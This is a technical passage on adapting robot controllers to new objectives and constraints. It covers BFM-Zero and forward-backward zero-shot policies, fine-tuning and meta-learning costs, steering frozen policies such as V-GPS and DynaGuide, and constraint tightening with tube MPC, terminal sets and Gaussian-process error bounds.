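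*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that partial guarantees can extend to rewards outside the span of the features φ. An engineer can fit the new reward to φ by regression and check the error on recorded states. A large error means that the policy will pursue a noticeably different objective from the one requested.

The input to the backward network B limits which rewards the policy can accept. Touati and Ollivier's original B takes a state and an action, but BFM-Zero's takes only a state, so it can represent a reward for lower motor torque only to the extent that the state reflects torque.

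### Behaviours missing from training

A reward may fit the features perfectly and still require a movement that the policy never learned. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that FB-CPR performs poorly on tasks unlike the human recordings it was trained on, such as movements on the ground, and that falling and standing up sometimes look unnatural. The policy also senses only its own body, so it can't navigate around obstacles or handle objects. The researchers suggest that adding these abilities might require planning at test time or fast adaptation.

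The training terms that keep the robot's movements human-like also remain in the policy's weights. BFM-Zero's policy learned to maximize

$$F(s,a,z)\cdot z + \lambda_D Q_D(s,a,z) + \lambda_R Q_R(s,a,z)$$

where Q_D rewards human-like movement and Q_R penalizes unsafe or damaging behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit or letting the feet slip. All three terms depend on z, but training included the last two for every z, so choosing a new z can't remove them. An operator who wanted an efficient but unnatural gait would still be working against Q_D, much as an action prior resists a new objective in a planner.

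### A change in the dynamics

Successor features and FB separate the reward from the predicted future, but the predicted future depends on both the policy and the physics. If a motor weakens, every stored prediction that involves that motor can be wrong. A planner needs to correct only its one-step model, and replanning then works out the longer-term effects.

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to study how people make decisions. Participants learned that two starting states each led through a middle state to a final state, and that one final state had a higher payout than the other. The experimenters then swapped either the payouts or the routes from the middle states to the final states, depending on the condition, and had participants practise again from the middle states only. Either change made the other starting state the better choice.

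An agent that plans with a one-step model can adapt to both new payouts and new routes. An agent with a stored successor representation can adapt to new payouts, but when the routes change, its predictions for the starting states still contain the old ones. People adapted better to new payouts than to new routes, as expected if they use a successor representation. They still adapted somewhat to new routes, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine stored predictions with some form of planning or replay.

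Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero under varied physics so that it could handle different conditions. They changed friction, shifted the centre of mass, pushed the robot and varied the mass of each body part by up to 5%. The policy also receives a short history of its movements, from which it can infer some of these conditions. When the researchers moved it to another simulator, all its scores changed by less than 7%.

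A larger change, 4 kg attached to the torso, made the real robot lose its balance on one leg and hit something within 5 seconds. A search in simulation, using the cross-entropy method, then found a better task vector z, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same network weights. This is a kind of planning over task vectors instead of actions, and it worked only because the policy already contained a suitable way to balance.

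*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that researchers have since extended FB to changing dynamics. It lists planning with general world models as another route to zero-shot control.

### Constraints as penalties

To avoid forbidden states f_1 to f_k on the way to a goal g, Touati and Ollivier set

$$z = B(g) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} B(f_i)$$

Their agents avoided the forbidden areas in two mazes, Ms. Pacman and a simulated arm task, in the example runs that they show.

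The formula still expresses a preference, because Q adds up expected rewards. Suppose a shortcut saves time worth 0.5 in reward but carries a 1% chance of entering a forbidden area, with a penalty of 10. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so the best policy takes the shortcut. A penalty above 50 would change that choice, but a less risky shortcut could still be worth taking.

Raising λ also reduces the goal's share of z. If B(g) and B(f_1) are perpendicular and equal in length, the goal component is only about a tenth of z's length at λ = 10. The learned features may also blur the edge of the forbidden area, so the agent may cross a corner of it or stay unnecessarily far away.

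BFM-Zero's safety limits are also penalties, and they are part of training. Training without them made the real robot highly unstable, although its scores in simulation were similar and sometimes better. A technician could not later narrow one joint's range just by editing the limit in Q_R, because the policy was trained with the old limit.

### Planning or a single forward pass

Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, argue for planning because a policy such as BFM-Zero can handle a new objective only if its learned features can express that objective and its trained behaviours can achieve it. MPC, they say, keeps costs and constraints explicit and optimizes against them through a dynamics model. They add that FB policies for humanoids depend on motion-capture data, which many other robots lack.

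A planner can be given any explicit cost that its model's variables can express, but their own results show that it may not be able to optimize that cost. They trained a dynamics model for a four-legged robot and wrote new costs at deployment. An ordinary neural network's predictions changed too abruptly when a foot touched the ground, which made it hard to improve a plan by following gradients. On the hardest behaviours, the planner succeeded in none of five attempts with that network and in all five with a smoother one. On easier behaviours, the smoother network typically cut the total cost by 10–50%.

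The main advantage of zero-shot policies is that they choose each action in one forward pass of a network. BFM-Zero has 440 million parameters in training, but the policy that runs on the robot has only 32 million and issues 50 commands a second. The operator computes z once for each new reward, whereas a planner searches again at every step.

These policies also need no separate terminal value, because F already predicts beyond any fixed horizon. However, the discount factor limits their effective horizon. BFM-Zero uses 0.98, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 36% of an immediate one. For goals that take longer, an operator or a higher-level planner can supply a sequence of task vectors, which is how BFM-Zero tracks long motions.

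Moore and colleagues did not test their planner against an FB policy, so the choice between them depends on which changes the operator expects. A policy that takes z suits a machine that has little time to compute and often switches among familiar movements. A planner is the safer choice when the new objective involves an exact limit or a quantity that nobody anticipated, as long as its model can predict that quantity.

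## Fine-tuning, meta-learning or replanning: comparing the costs

An operator can adapt a trained policy to a new objective without replacing it with a planner. The options are to train the policy further, prepare it in advance to adapt quickly, make the objective one of its inputs, retrain it inside a learned model, or leave its weights unchanged and choose among the actions it proposes.

These options differ mainly in when the cost arises. Let D be the cost of preparation, A the cost of each change of objective, and c the cost of each action. A controller that goes through m changes and takes N actions then costs

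$$D + mA + Nc$$

Replanning has a small A and a large c, while fine-tuning has the reverse. Meta-learning and policies that take the objective as an input reduce A by increasing D.

### Training the policy further

Fine-tuning continues training an existing policy, usually with far less data than the original training. With reinforcement learning, this means further trial and error under the new reward. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) fine-tuned policies on new levels of the video game Coinrun for 2 million steps per level. A real machine taking 10 actions a second would need about 56 hours for that many steps.

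Large robot policies more often learn from demonstrations. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Demonstrations change the objective only if they show the new behaviour, so teaching a robot to save energy this way requires recordings of low-energy movement.

Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six VLAs on simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates for five of them on a set of ten short tasks and a set of ten long ones. Each demonstration count covers a whole set, so 50 means about five per task.

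| Policy | Short tasks, 50 demonstrations | Short tasks, 432 | Long tasks, 100 | Long tasks, 379 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.0% | 97.7% | 49.8% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 97.2% | 86.8% | 98.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 73.0% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 30.8% | 97.2% | 56.0% | 88.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 60.5% | 97.2% | 52.0% | 89.8% |

The policies are almost equal on the short tasks with all the data, but differ by a factor of three with 50 demonstrations. GR00T N1.5 did better than its two successors with few demonstrations of short tasks, so a newer policy doesn't always need less data to adapt. All these figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably slightly optimistic.

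Training only the part of the network that outputs actions saves computation, but it works only for some policies. On the long tasks, it cut π0.5's success rate from 98% to 47%, while the success rates of the three GR00T policies in the table changed by at most 6 points. Chand and Villa Floran suggest this is because GR00T's developers kept the vision-language part largely fixed during pretraining, whereas π0.5's developers trained both parts together. The two families differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

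Other recent studies give an idea of the range of costs:

- *FineVLA* (2026) used 50 demonstrations for each of 12 real tabletop tasks and trained for about 1.5 days on eight A800 graphics processors, or roughly 288 processor-hours.
- *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 40 demonstrations for each of eight real tasks and 60,000 training steps, also on eight A800s.
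- *Imagining Recovery* (2026) used 100 demonstrations for each of three skills and fine-tuned all of π0.5 on a single H200.
- *RobotAgentBench* (2026) fine-tuned eleven policies for a household robot with demonstrations from a 101.8-hour simulated dataset.
- *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) describes a much smaller update for π0.5, which adapts it to a single demonstration in 100 steps with two samples each. The main fine-tuning in the same study took 30,000 steps with 32 samples each.

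Planning at test time doesn't always remove the need for fine-tuning. *τ0-VLA* (2026) uses a world model to guide a robot policy's decisions, but still fine-tunes the policy on a small set of demonstrations for each deployment task.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the policy already had. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Octo, a small general-purpose policy, on one robot dataset, and its average success on four simulated tasks fell from 30% to 22%. Octo had already seen that dataset in pretraining, so this didn't test learning a new objective. To check for such damage, *DATAFARM* (2026) evaluates a fine-tuned policy on tasks outside its new training set as well as on the target tasks.

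### Preparing the policy to adapt

Meta-learning trains a policy on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), looks for starting weights θ that work well after a small update. For each training task i with loss L_i, it takes a gradient step and then judges θ by the loss after that step:

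$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

Here α is the step size. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 2, and its reward was minus the difference between its speed and the target. It could adapt to a new target speed with a single gradient step.

That quick step requires long preparation. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2018) describes a setup with 20 runs of 200 actions for each gradient step, 40 tasks for each update of θ, and up to 500 updates. Adapting to a new speed therefore takes 4,000 actions, or 80 seconds at 50 actions a second. The preparation takes up to 80 million actions, not counting the extra runs that measure performance after each adaptation.

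PEARL adapts to a new task without changing its weights. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) describes a policy that takes a task variable z as an input, and another network that infers z from recent states, actions and rewards. On a new task, the agent samples a value of z, acts on it, updates its estimate of z from the rewards it receives, and samples again. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that keeping the policy fixed at this stage is a design choice.

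Mandi and colleagues compared meta-learning with the simpler approach of training one policy on all the training tasks, then fine-tuning it on the new one. They used 11 simulated manipulation tasks, training on ten at a time and testing on the remaining one. Without demonstrations of the test task, the simpler approach did as well as Reptile, a close relative of MAML, and much better than PEARL. The researchers suspect that PEARL never learned to infer tasks from rewards because the training tasks looked so different that a single image was enough to identify them.

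Changing one machine's objective is often closer to the conditions PEARL was designed for. The robot and its surroundings look the same whether it should run fast or slowly, so the agent must identify the task from the rewards. Mandi and colleagues call this variation adaptation and consider it easier than learning a new task. Their results therefore count more strongly against using meta-learning for new tasks than against using it for new speeds or cost weights.

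In either case, someone has to score the agent's behaviour while it adapts, and it may behave badly until it has. Meta-learning makes most sense when the operator can score behaviour but can't specify the objective. An operator who can state the desired speed could use a policy that takes the speed as an input.

### Making the objective an input

A conditioned policy can take cost weights or limits as inputs, in addition to a goal. Its designers choose a range of values and train the policy on samples from that range. Changing the objective within the range then takes no further training and almost no extra computation.

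Explicit MPC does the same for the MPC problem by solving it in advance for a range of states and settings. Suppose a cart at position x moves by u in one step and should approach a setpoint r. If the cost is wu² + (x + u − r)² and the cart can't move by more than u_max, the best move is

$$u = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-x}{1+w},\; -u_{\max},\; u_{\max}\right)$$

where clip replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. With x = 2, r = 5, w = 1 and u_max = 1, the unrestricted move is 1.5, so the cart moves by 1. Raising u_max to 2 lets it move by the full 1.5.

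For a fixed w, the solution has three regions, depending on whether the upper limit, the lower limit or neither applies. In each region, u is a linear function of x, r and u_max. Problems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and linear constraints also have solutions made up of regions with a linear formula in each, so the controller can store these in a table and look up the formula for the current region. The setpoint and the limit can be inputs to this table, but w can't, because u doesn't depend on it linearly, so a new weight generally requires a new table.

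The number of regions can grow quickly. Each action can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a 10-step horizon with one action per step gives up to 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, although many may never occur. Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies*, note that explicit MPC for random disturbances becomes intractable even for fairly simple systems.

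Differentiable predictive control (DPC) replaces the table with a neural network. *Deep Learning Alternative to Explicit Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2020) describes a version whose inputs can include upcoming setpoints and limits. In simplified form, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\xi}\left[\sum_{k}\ell(x_k,u_k;\xi)+p\big(h(x_k;\xi)\big)\right], \qquad u_k=\pi_W(x_k;\xi)$$

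Here ξ contains the settings of the objective and constraints, W is the network's weights, and p penalizes violations of the constraint h. The training procedure samples starting states and settings, simulates the policy through a dynamics model, and adjusts W by gradient descent on the total cost. It needs no example solutions from an existing controller. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2020), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees*, report that the method scales better than explicit MPC and needs less computation than MPC solved online, without losing performance. Their guarantees are probabilistic and cover linear systems.

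Iqbal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Function Encoder-Based Differentiable Predictive Control*, extended DPC to nonlinear systems whose dynamics can change. They compared it with online MPC in simulation:

| System | DPC error | MPC error | DPC time | MPC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.53 s | 1.21 s |
| Two connected tanks | 0.0085 | 0.0042 | 1.13 s | 6.75 s |
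| Yeast metabolism | 0.1803 | 0.0323 | 5.89 s | 136.07 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 0.0220 | 0.0242 | 1.93 s | 155.85 s |

Iqbal and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.3 to 71.5 times, although their timings for the drone imply about 81. DPC's error was twice MPC's for the tanks and over five times MPC's for the yeast model. Part of that gap may be because MPC had the exact dynamics, while DPC had to learn them. The experiments varied the dynamics and the setpoints, so they don't show how well the policy would handle new cost weights or limits.

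DPC's constraints are penalties, so a new limit passed to the network is not guaranteed to hold. The policy also can't respond to a kind of cost that its designers left out of ξ. Forward-backward policies accept a wider range of rewards, but their learned features similarly restrict which ones they can handle.

### Retraining inside a learned model

If the policy doesn't take the new cost function as an input, an engineer can train a new policy on predictions from a learned model, as Dreamer and DreamerV2 do.

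*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which prepares a model for objectives not yet chosen. It first explores without reward, looking for experience that will teach the model the most. Once it has a reward function, it trains a policy inside the model. On some simulated control tasks, policies trained without further interaction matched Dreamer, which had the reward from the start. With a little extra experience, the policies eventually matched or outperformed Dreamer.

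Retraining a policy inside a model uses processor time instead of real trials, so it suits machines for which trials are slow or dangerous. But the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, as a planner can. It then repeats the mistake until someone corrects the model and retrains the policy, whereas a planner can use the corrected model at the next step.

Another option is to train only a small addition to an existing policy. *Dream to Remember* (2026) keeps a robot policy frozen and trains a second policy to choose the random noise from which the first generates its actions. This training can happen entirely inside a world model if the model is accurate enough. To discourage the second policy from exploiting the world model's prediction errors, the method penalizes actions that differ too much from the frozen policy's usual ones.

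### Steering a frozen policy

Steering methods treat a trained policy as a prior over actions and add a score. V-GPS, by Nakamoto and colleagues, samples up to 50 actions from the frozen policy at each step, scores them with a learned Q-value and executes the best one. It doesn't require access to the policy's weights. On six real tasks, it raised Octo's average success rate from 24% to 44% and increased the time per decision from 75 to 120 milliseconds.

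However, V-GPS scored candidates on completing the instructed task, so it improved performance on the old objective. An operator who wanted gentler or more efficient movements would need to train a new value function. Sampling more candidates can also reduce performance. With one kind of value function, success on a simulated task was 59% with 10 candidates but 35% with 100, below the 49% that Octo achieved without steering. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute this drop to exploitation of errors in the value function.

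DynaGuide comes closer to changing the objective. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, specify what they want with pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes. A dynamics model predicts a representation ẑ of the outcome of an action sequence, and the score is

$$d=\log\sum_i e^{-\lVert \hat z-z_i^+\rVert^2/\sigma}-\log\sum_j e^{-\lVert \hat z-z_j^-\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

where the z⁺ represent wanted outcomes, the z⁻ represent unwanted ones, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. DynaGuide uses d to guide the frozen policy's noise removal, as Diffuser does with a reward. Adding or removing a picture changes the objective without any training.

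In simulated tasks with drawers, switches and similar parts, DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour 70% of the time, nearly nine times as often as the unsteered policy. A goal-conditioned policy was almost perfect on the same tasks. But when only the target object was in the right position in the goal pictures, that policy succeeded less than 10% of the time, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times better on average.

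Steering still depends on what the frozen policy can do. When Du and Song removed 99% of the examples of turning on a switch from the policy's training data, DynaGuide still got the policy to turn it on 40% of the time, more often than using the same score to rank samples did. On a real robot trained only to arrange cups, DynaGuide doubled the number of times the robot touched a computer mouse, but the robot still went to the cups more often.

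Later methods use similar scores with larger policies. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) guides a frozen VLA with the gradient of a learned Q-value. *RL²-VLA* (2026) mixes a VLA's proposals with those of a small policy trained by reinforcement learning, which gives a wider range of candidates.

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) combined a frozen π0 with a world model and a value model that scores progress towards a written instruction. It also added simple movements, such as moving the gripper left or closing it, to π0's proposals. Across 80 real trials with unfamiliar objects, success rose from 23.75% to 66.25% without training on data from the test site. Choosing at random from the same candidates failed, so the improvement depended on the scores.

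DREAMSTEER chooses once every five control steps, and each choice takes about 13 seconds because it evaluates 13 candidates at about one second each. Cui and colleagues say that processing the candidates in parallel could make it much faster.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose a planner uses 50 milliseconds of processor time per action, a policy uses 0.5 milliseconds, and fine-tuning the policy for a new objective takes 10 processor-hours, or 36,000 seconds. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, though the times per action are close to those measured for PLDM and a trained policy. The two approaches cost the same after

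$$N=\frac{36{,}000}{0.050-0.0005}\approx 727{,}000 \text{ actions}$$

At 10 actions a second, that is about 20 hours of operation. If the objective changes sooner, planning uses less processor time, and if it lasts longer, fine-tuning does. The table gives the totals for 30 days of continuous operation:

| The objective changes every | Planning | Fine-tuning each time |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 360 processor-hours | 7,204 processor-hours |
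| 8 hours | 360 | 904 |
| 24 hours | 360 | 304 |
| 10 days | 360 | 34 |
| 30 days | 360 | 14 |

The number of machines matters as much as the frequency of changes. If 100 robots have the same new objective, they can share one fine-tuned policy, but each has to do its own planning. Together they reach the break-even point of 727,000 actions in about 12 minutes. If each robot has a different objective, the break-even point stays at 20 hours per robot.

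With FineVLA's 288 processor-hours instead of 10, the break-even time would be about 24 days. But a planner that can handle the same tasks might need far more than 50 milliseconds per action, as DREAMSTEER does.

The calculation leaves out several costs:

- **Latency.** At 50 actions a second, the formula gives a break-even time of about 4 hours, but a planner that needs 50 milliseconds can't meet a 20-millisecond deadline. Fine-tuning causes a different delay, because the machine has to wait or keep its old behaviour until training finishes.
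- **Data collection.** If each of 600 demonstrations takes two minutes including the reset, collecting them takes 20 hours of a person's time. That probably costs more than the 10 processor-hours.
- **Validation.** If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Chand and Villa Floran tested each checkpoint in 400 simulated episodes, which would take nearly 7 hours on a real robot at one minute each. Both approaches need tests of the new objective, but a fine-tuned policy also needs tests of its old abilities if the operator still relies on them.

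Processor-hours also vary in price. Planning on an onboard computer that would otherwise be idle may cost little more than electricity, while fine-tuning a large policy may require renting several data-centre processors.

### When to use each option

| Option | What each change needs | Main risk | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | A new cost, and sometimes data to train a reward model | Model errors and slow decisions | Objectives change often or in unforeseen ways, and there is time to plan |
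| Fine-tuning | Demonstrations or real trials, then training | Loss of old abilities | The objective will last or many machines share it, or it needs a movement that the policy lacks |
| MAML | Scored trials and a few gradient steps | Poor adaptation to unfamiliar kinds of task | Similar changes recur, and the operator can score behaviour but not specify the objective |
| PEARL | Scored trials, with no change to the weights | Failure to infer an unfamiliar task | The same conditions hold, and the machine can't run training |
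| Retraining inside a model | A reward function and processor time | A policy that exploits model errors | The objective will last, decisions must be fast, and real trials are expensive |
| Conditioned policy or DPC | New input values | Poor behaviour outside the training range, and no guarantee on limits | Designers know the range of objectives in advance |
| Explicit MPC | New setpoints or limits | Too many regions to store | The system is small and close to linear, and limits must hold |
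| Steering a frozen policy | A new score for its proposals | No suitable proposal to choose | The policy can already do what is needed but does so unreliably, or its weights are inaccessible |

An operator who doesn't know how long an objective will last can start by planning and fine-tune after the break-even point. If the objective changes before then, planning will have used less processor time than fine-tuning would have. If it lasts longer, the operator will have spent 10 extra processor-hours on planning and another 10 on fine-tuning, twice what fine-tuning immediately would have taken. This rule therefore never uses more than twice the extra processor time of the best choice in hindsight, where "extra" means beyond what the policy itself would use. Data from the planning period can also reduce the processor time needed for fine-tuning, because a policy can learn by copying the planner's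 actions, as Zhou and colleagues' small network did.

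## Adding a constraint to a running controller and tightening it for model error

An operator who adds a limit to a planner has to decide how strictly to enforce it, how much room to leave for prediction errors, and what the machine should do if no plan can meet it. A cart on a rail illustrates each decision. At every step the controller moves the cart by u, and a disturbance w that the model can't predict shifts it a little more:

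$$x^+ = x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1$$

Here x is the cart's position and x⁺ is its position one step later. The operator adds the limit x ≤ 1.

### Four ways to write the limit

With a hard constraint, the solver accepts only plans in which every predicted position is at most 1. The constraint applies only to predictions, so a disturbance can still push the real cart past the limit. If no plan satisfies the constraint, the solver has no action to return.

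A soft constraint avoids this infeasibility. It replaces the limit with x_k ≤ 1 + s_k, where s_k ≥ 0 is a slack variable for each step k, and adds a penalty ρs_k to the objective. If the limit was the only cause of infeasibility, the solver can now always return a plan, and s_k is the amount by which that plan exceeds the limit at step k.

How well a soft constraint holds depends on ρ. Suppose the cart's target is at 2 and the cost is (x − 2)². At the limit, x = 1, moving further reduces the cost at a rate of 2 per unit of distance, so the cart stops at exactly 1 for any ρ above 2, but at 1.5 for ρ = 1. If the operator later doubles the weight on reaching the target, the threshold rises to 4, and values of ρ between 2 and 4 no longer keep the cart within the limit. With a squared penalty, ρs², the cart in this example always stops past the limit, at 1 + 1/(1+ρ), which is 1.01 for ρ = 99.

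An engineer can also leave out the slack variable and add the penalty ρ·max(0, x_k − 1) directly to the cost. For a solver that finds the exact minimum, this is equivalent to the soft constraint, with the same threshold for ρ. Sampling planners don't find the exact minimum, so their plans can violate the constraint even when ρ is above the threshold.

A chance constraint requires the limit to hold with at least a chosen probability p:

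$$\Pr(x_k \le 1) \ge p$$

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) uses this form because its model predicts a probability distribution for each future state. If the predicted position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the planner must keep the mean position below about 0.92 for p = 95%, or about 0.88 for p = 99%.

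The probability applies to each step separately. If the cart runs along a 95% constraint for 100 steps and the errors are independent, it has a 0.6% chance of never exceeding the limit. The violation rate will also be higher than planned if the model's uncertainty estimates are too low.

### Penalties in sampling planners

A sampling planner uses a penalty only to rank or weight the candidates it has drawn, so if they all exceed the limit, the best one does too. Averaging also lets candidates that exceed the limit influence the plan, which may partly explain why MBOP's walker exceeded its height limit about a fifth of the time.

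In *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues (2026) analyse a planner that reweights a learned distribution of plans, much as Huang and colleagues do with a reward. The planner multiplies the probability of each plan by exp(−βΦ), where Φ is the penalty for violations and β is its weight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prove that raising β never makes violations more likely, but that the probability of a violation is guaranteed to reach zero only as β goes to infinity. For example, suppose 10% of the plans in the learned distribution satisfy the limit and the rest all have a penalty of 0.01. With β = 100, the planner draws a violating plan 77% of the time. With β = 1,000, the rate falls to 0.04%, but sampling from the reweighted distribution becomes harder.

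A planner can instead discard every candidate that exceeds the limit. This makes the limit a hard constraint on the predicted plans, but it may leave no candidates. If 1% of candidates satisfy the limit, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none that do.

### Leaving a margin for prediction error

Even a hard constraint needs a margin, because the real cart doesn't follow the plan exactly. In constraint tightening, the engineer works out how far the two can drift apart and subtracts that distance from the limit:

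1. Bound the error in a single step. Here it is 0.1.
2. Work out how the errors add up. Let z be the planned position, v the planned move and e = x − z the gap between the real cart and the plan. If the cart simply carries out the planned moves, then e⁺ = e + w, and the largest possible gap grows by 0.1 at every step.
3. Add feedback that corrects the gap. If the cart moves by u = v − 0.5(x − z), then e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Half of each error disappears at the next step, so the largest gap after k steps is 0.2(1 − 0.5^k).
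4. Plan with the limit reduced by the largest gap at each step.
5. Reserve enough control effort for the feedback. The gap never exceeds 0.2, so the corrections never exceed 0.1. If the cart can move by at most 0.5 per step, the plan may use only 0.4.

| Steps ahead | Margin without feedback | Margin with feedback | Limit on the plan with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
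| 3 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1998 | 0.8002 |

Without feedback, the planned position ten steps ahead can't be above 0, so a cart at 0.5 would have to plan to back away from a limit it is nowhere near. With feedback, the margin never exceeds 0.2. Raising the gain to 1 would keep the margin at 0.1, but corrections that strong can cause oscillations in machines that respond with a delay.

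In 2001, Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa published a method with margins that grow over the horizon. Tube MPC, in the form Mayne, Seron and Raković published in 2005, uses the largest margin throughout. The tube is a band of constant width around the planned path, here 0.2 on each side, and the feedback keeps the real cart inside it. The tube MPC planner can start its plan anywhere within 0.2 of the measured position, whereas the 2001 method starts from the measured position.

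### Making sure that the next problem has a solution

A plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. Suppose a heavier cart travels at 2 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it plans only half a second ahead, continuing at full speed appears safe until the wall is 1 metre away, when the cart can no longer avoid a collision.

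A terminal set prevents this by restricting where plans may end. For this cart, the remaining distance d and speed v at the end of the plan must satisfy d ≥ v²/2, so the cart still has room to stop. In general, a terminal set needs a backup controller that can keep the machine inside the set indefinitely without breaking any constraint.

With a terminal set, the planner can construct a solution to the next problem from its current plan. It drops the action just executed, keeps the others and adds one action from the backup controller at the end. If the model is exact, this shifted plan satisfies all the constraints, so a solution exists at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

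With disturbances, the shifted plan has to start from a slightly different position, and the growing margins leave room for this. In the example with feedback, the margin rises from 0.15 at step 2 to 0.175 at step 3. When the old step 3 becomes the new step 2, its margin therefore shrinks by 0.025. This is just enough to absorb a first-step error of 0.1, which feedback has halved twice to 0.025 by then.

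Terminal sets are often hard to find. The thesis *Predictive Mechanisms for Safe Learning in Control Systems* describes how to repeatedly improve the set and the terminal cost from recorded trajectories. The method uses soft constraints during training, when the model and the first controllers may be poor enough to cause violations.

### When the limit arrives during operation

Recursive feasibility depends on the previous plan having satisfied the same constraints. When an operator adds a limit, the previous plan was made without it, so feasibility has to be established again from the current state.

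When a constraint is added, the controller's current state may have no plan that satisfies it. If someone closes off an area 1.5 metres ahead of a cart travelling at 2 m/s, the cart will enter the area at 1 m/s and stop half a metre inside, even if it brakes immediately. A planner that treats the closed area as a hard constraint then has no solution to return, even though braking is most important at that moment.

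The new limit can also invalidate the terminal set, because the backup controller may steer the system through the closed area while bringing it to rest. The engineer then has to find a smaller set that the system never leaves under the backup controller, or design a new backup controller. Removing the closed area from the old set isn't enough, because the backup controller could still steer the system from the remaining part into the closed area.

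Before applying the limit, the controller can solve the new problem from the current state to see whether a solution exists. If it doesn't, there are several fallbacks:

- Keep the old limits until the new problem has a solution. This suits a limit that is not urgent, such as one meant to reduce wear.
- Move the limit gradually from a value that the current plan satisfies to the new one.
- Make the limit soft, with a high cost for slack. The cart then brakes at once and backs out of the closed area.
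- Relax a less important limit, as operators of industrial plants do by ranking their limits.
- Follow the last acceptable plan and then the backup controller, if both satisfy the new limit.
- Stop, if standing still is safe. A wheeled cart can usually do this, but a robot halfway through a jump can't.

A safety filter uses similar calculations to check actions from another controller. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced a scheme that changes a proposed action as little as necessary to keep the system safe.

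### Where the error bound comes from

The cart's margins all follow from the bound of 0.1. With a learned model, someone has to estimate that bound, and the error usually varies from state to state.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, with σ larger where data is scarce. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, start from an approximate physical model and use a Gaussian process to learn its error g. They rely on an earlier result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state and action z satisfies

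$$|\mu(z)-g(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z), \qquad \beta = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here λ describes the measurement noise, and γ_n is the most information about g that n measurements could provide. The engineer has to assume B, an upper limit on how large and irregular g can be. The bound may fail if B is too small, for example when a foot hits the ground and the real dynamics change more abruptly than assumed.

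The SafeMPC planner tracks an ellipsoid that should contain the real state. At each step, it moves the ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics and enlarges it to cover the Gaussian process's error bound and the linearization error. Feedback in the plan shrinks the ellipsoid again. Every ellipsoid has to fit within the constraints, and the last one also has to fit inside the terminal set. If the solver finds no such plan, SafeMPC follows the previous plan and then switches to a backup controller.

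Under these assumptions, the machine satisfies its constraints with probability at least 1 − δ over its whole operation. This guarantee is much stronger than a chance constraint on each step, but it also requires a terminal set and backup controller that work on the real machine. Koller and colleagues say these are difficult to find for general systems.

The experiment tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum that could fall over. It used a fixed β of 2 instead of the theoretical value, which can be overly cautious, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiment. Among horizons of 1 to 5 steps, the planner learned the most about the pendulum with 4. With 5, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the terminal set, which ruled out many informative plans. The terminal set was the only limit on the pendulum's state, and the constraints stayed the same during operation.

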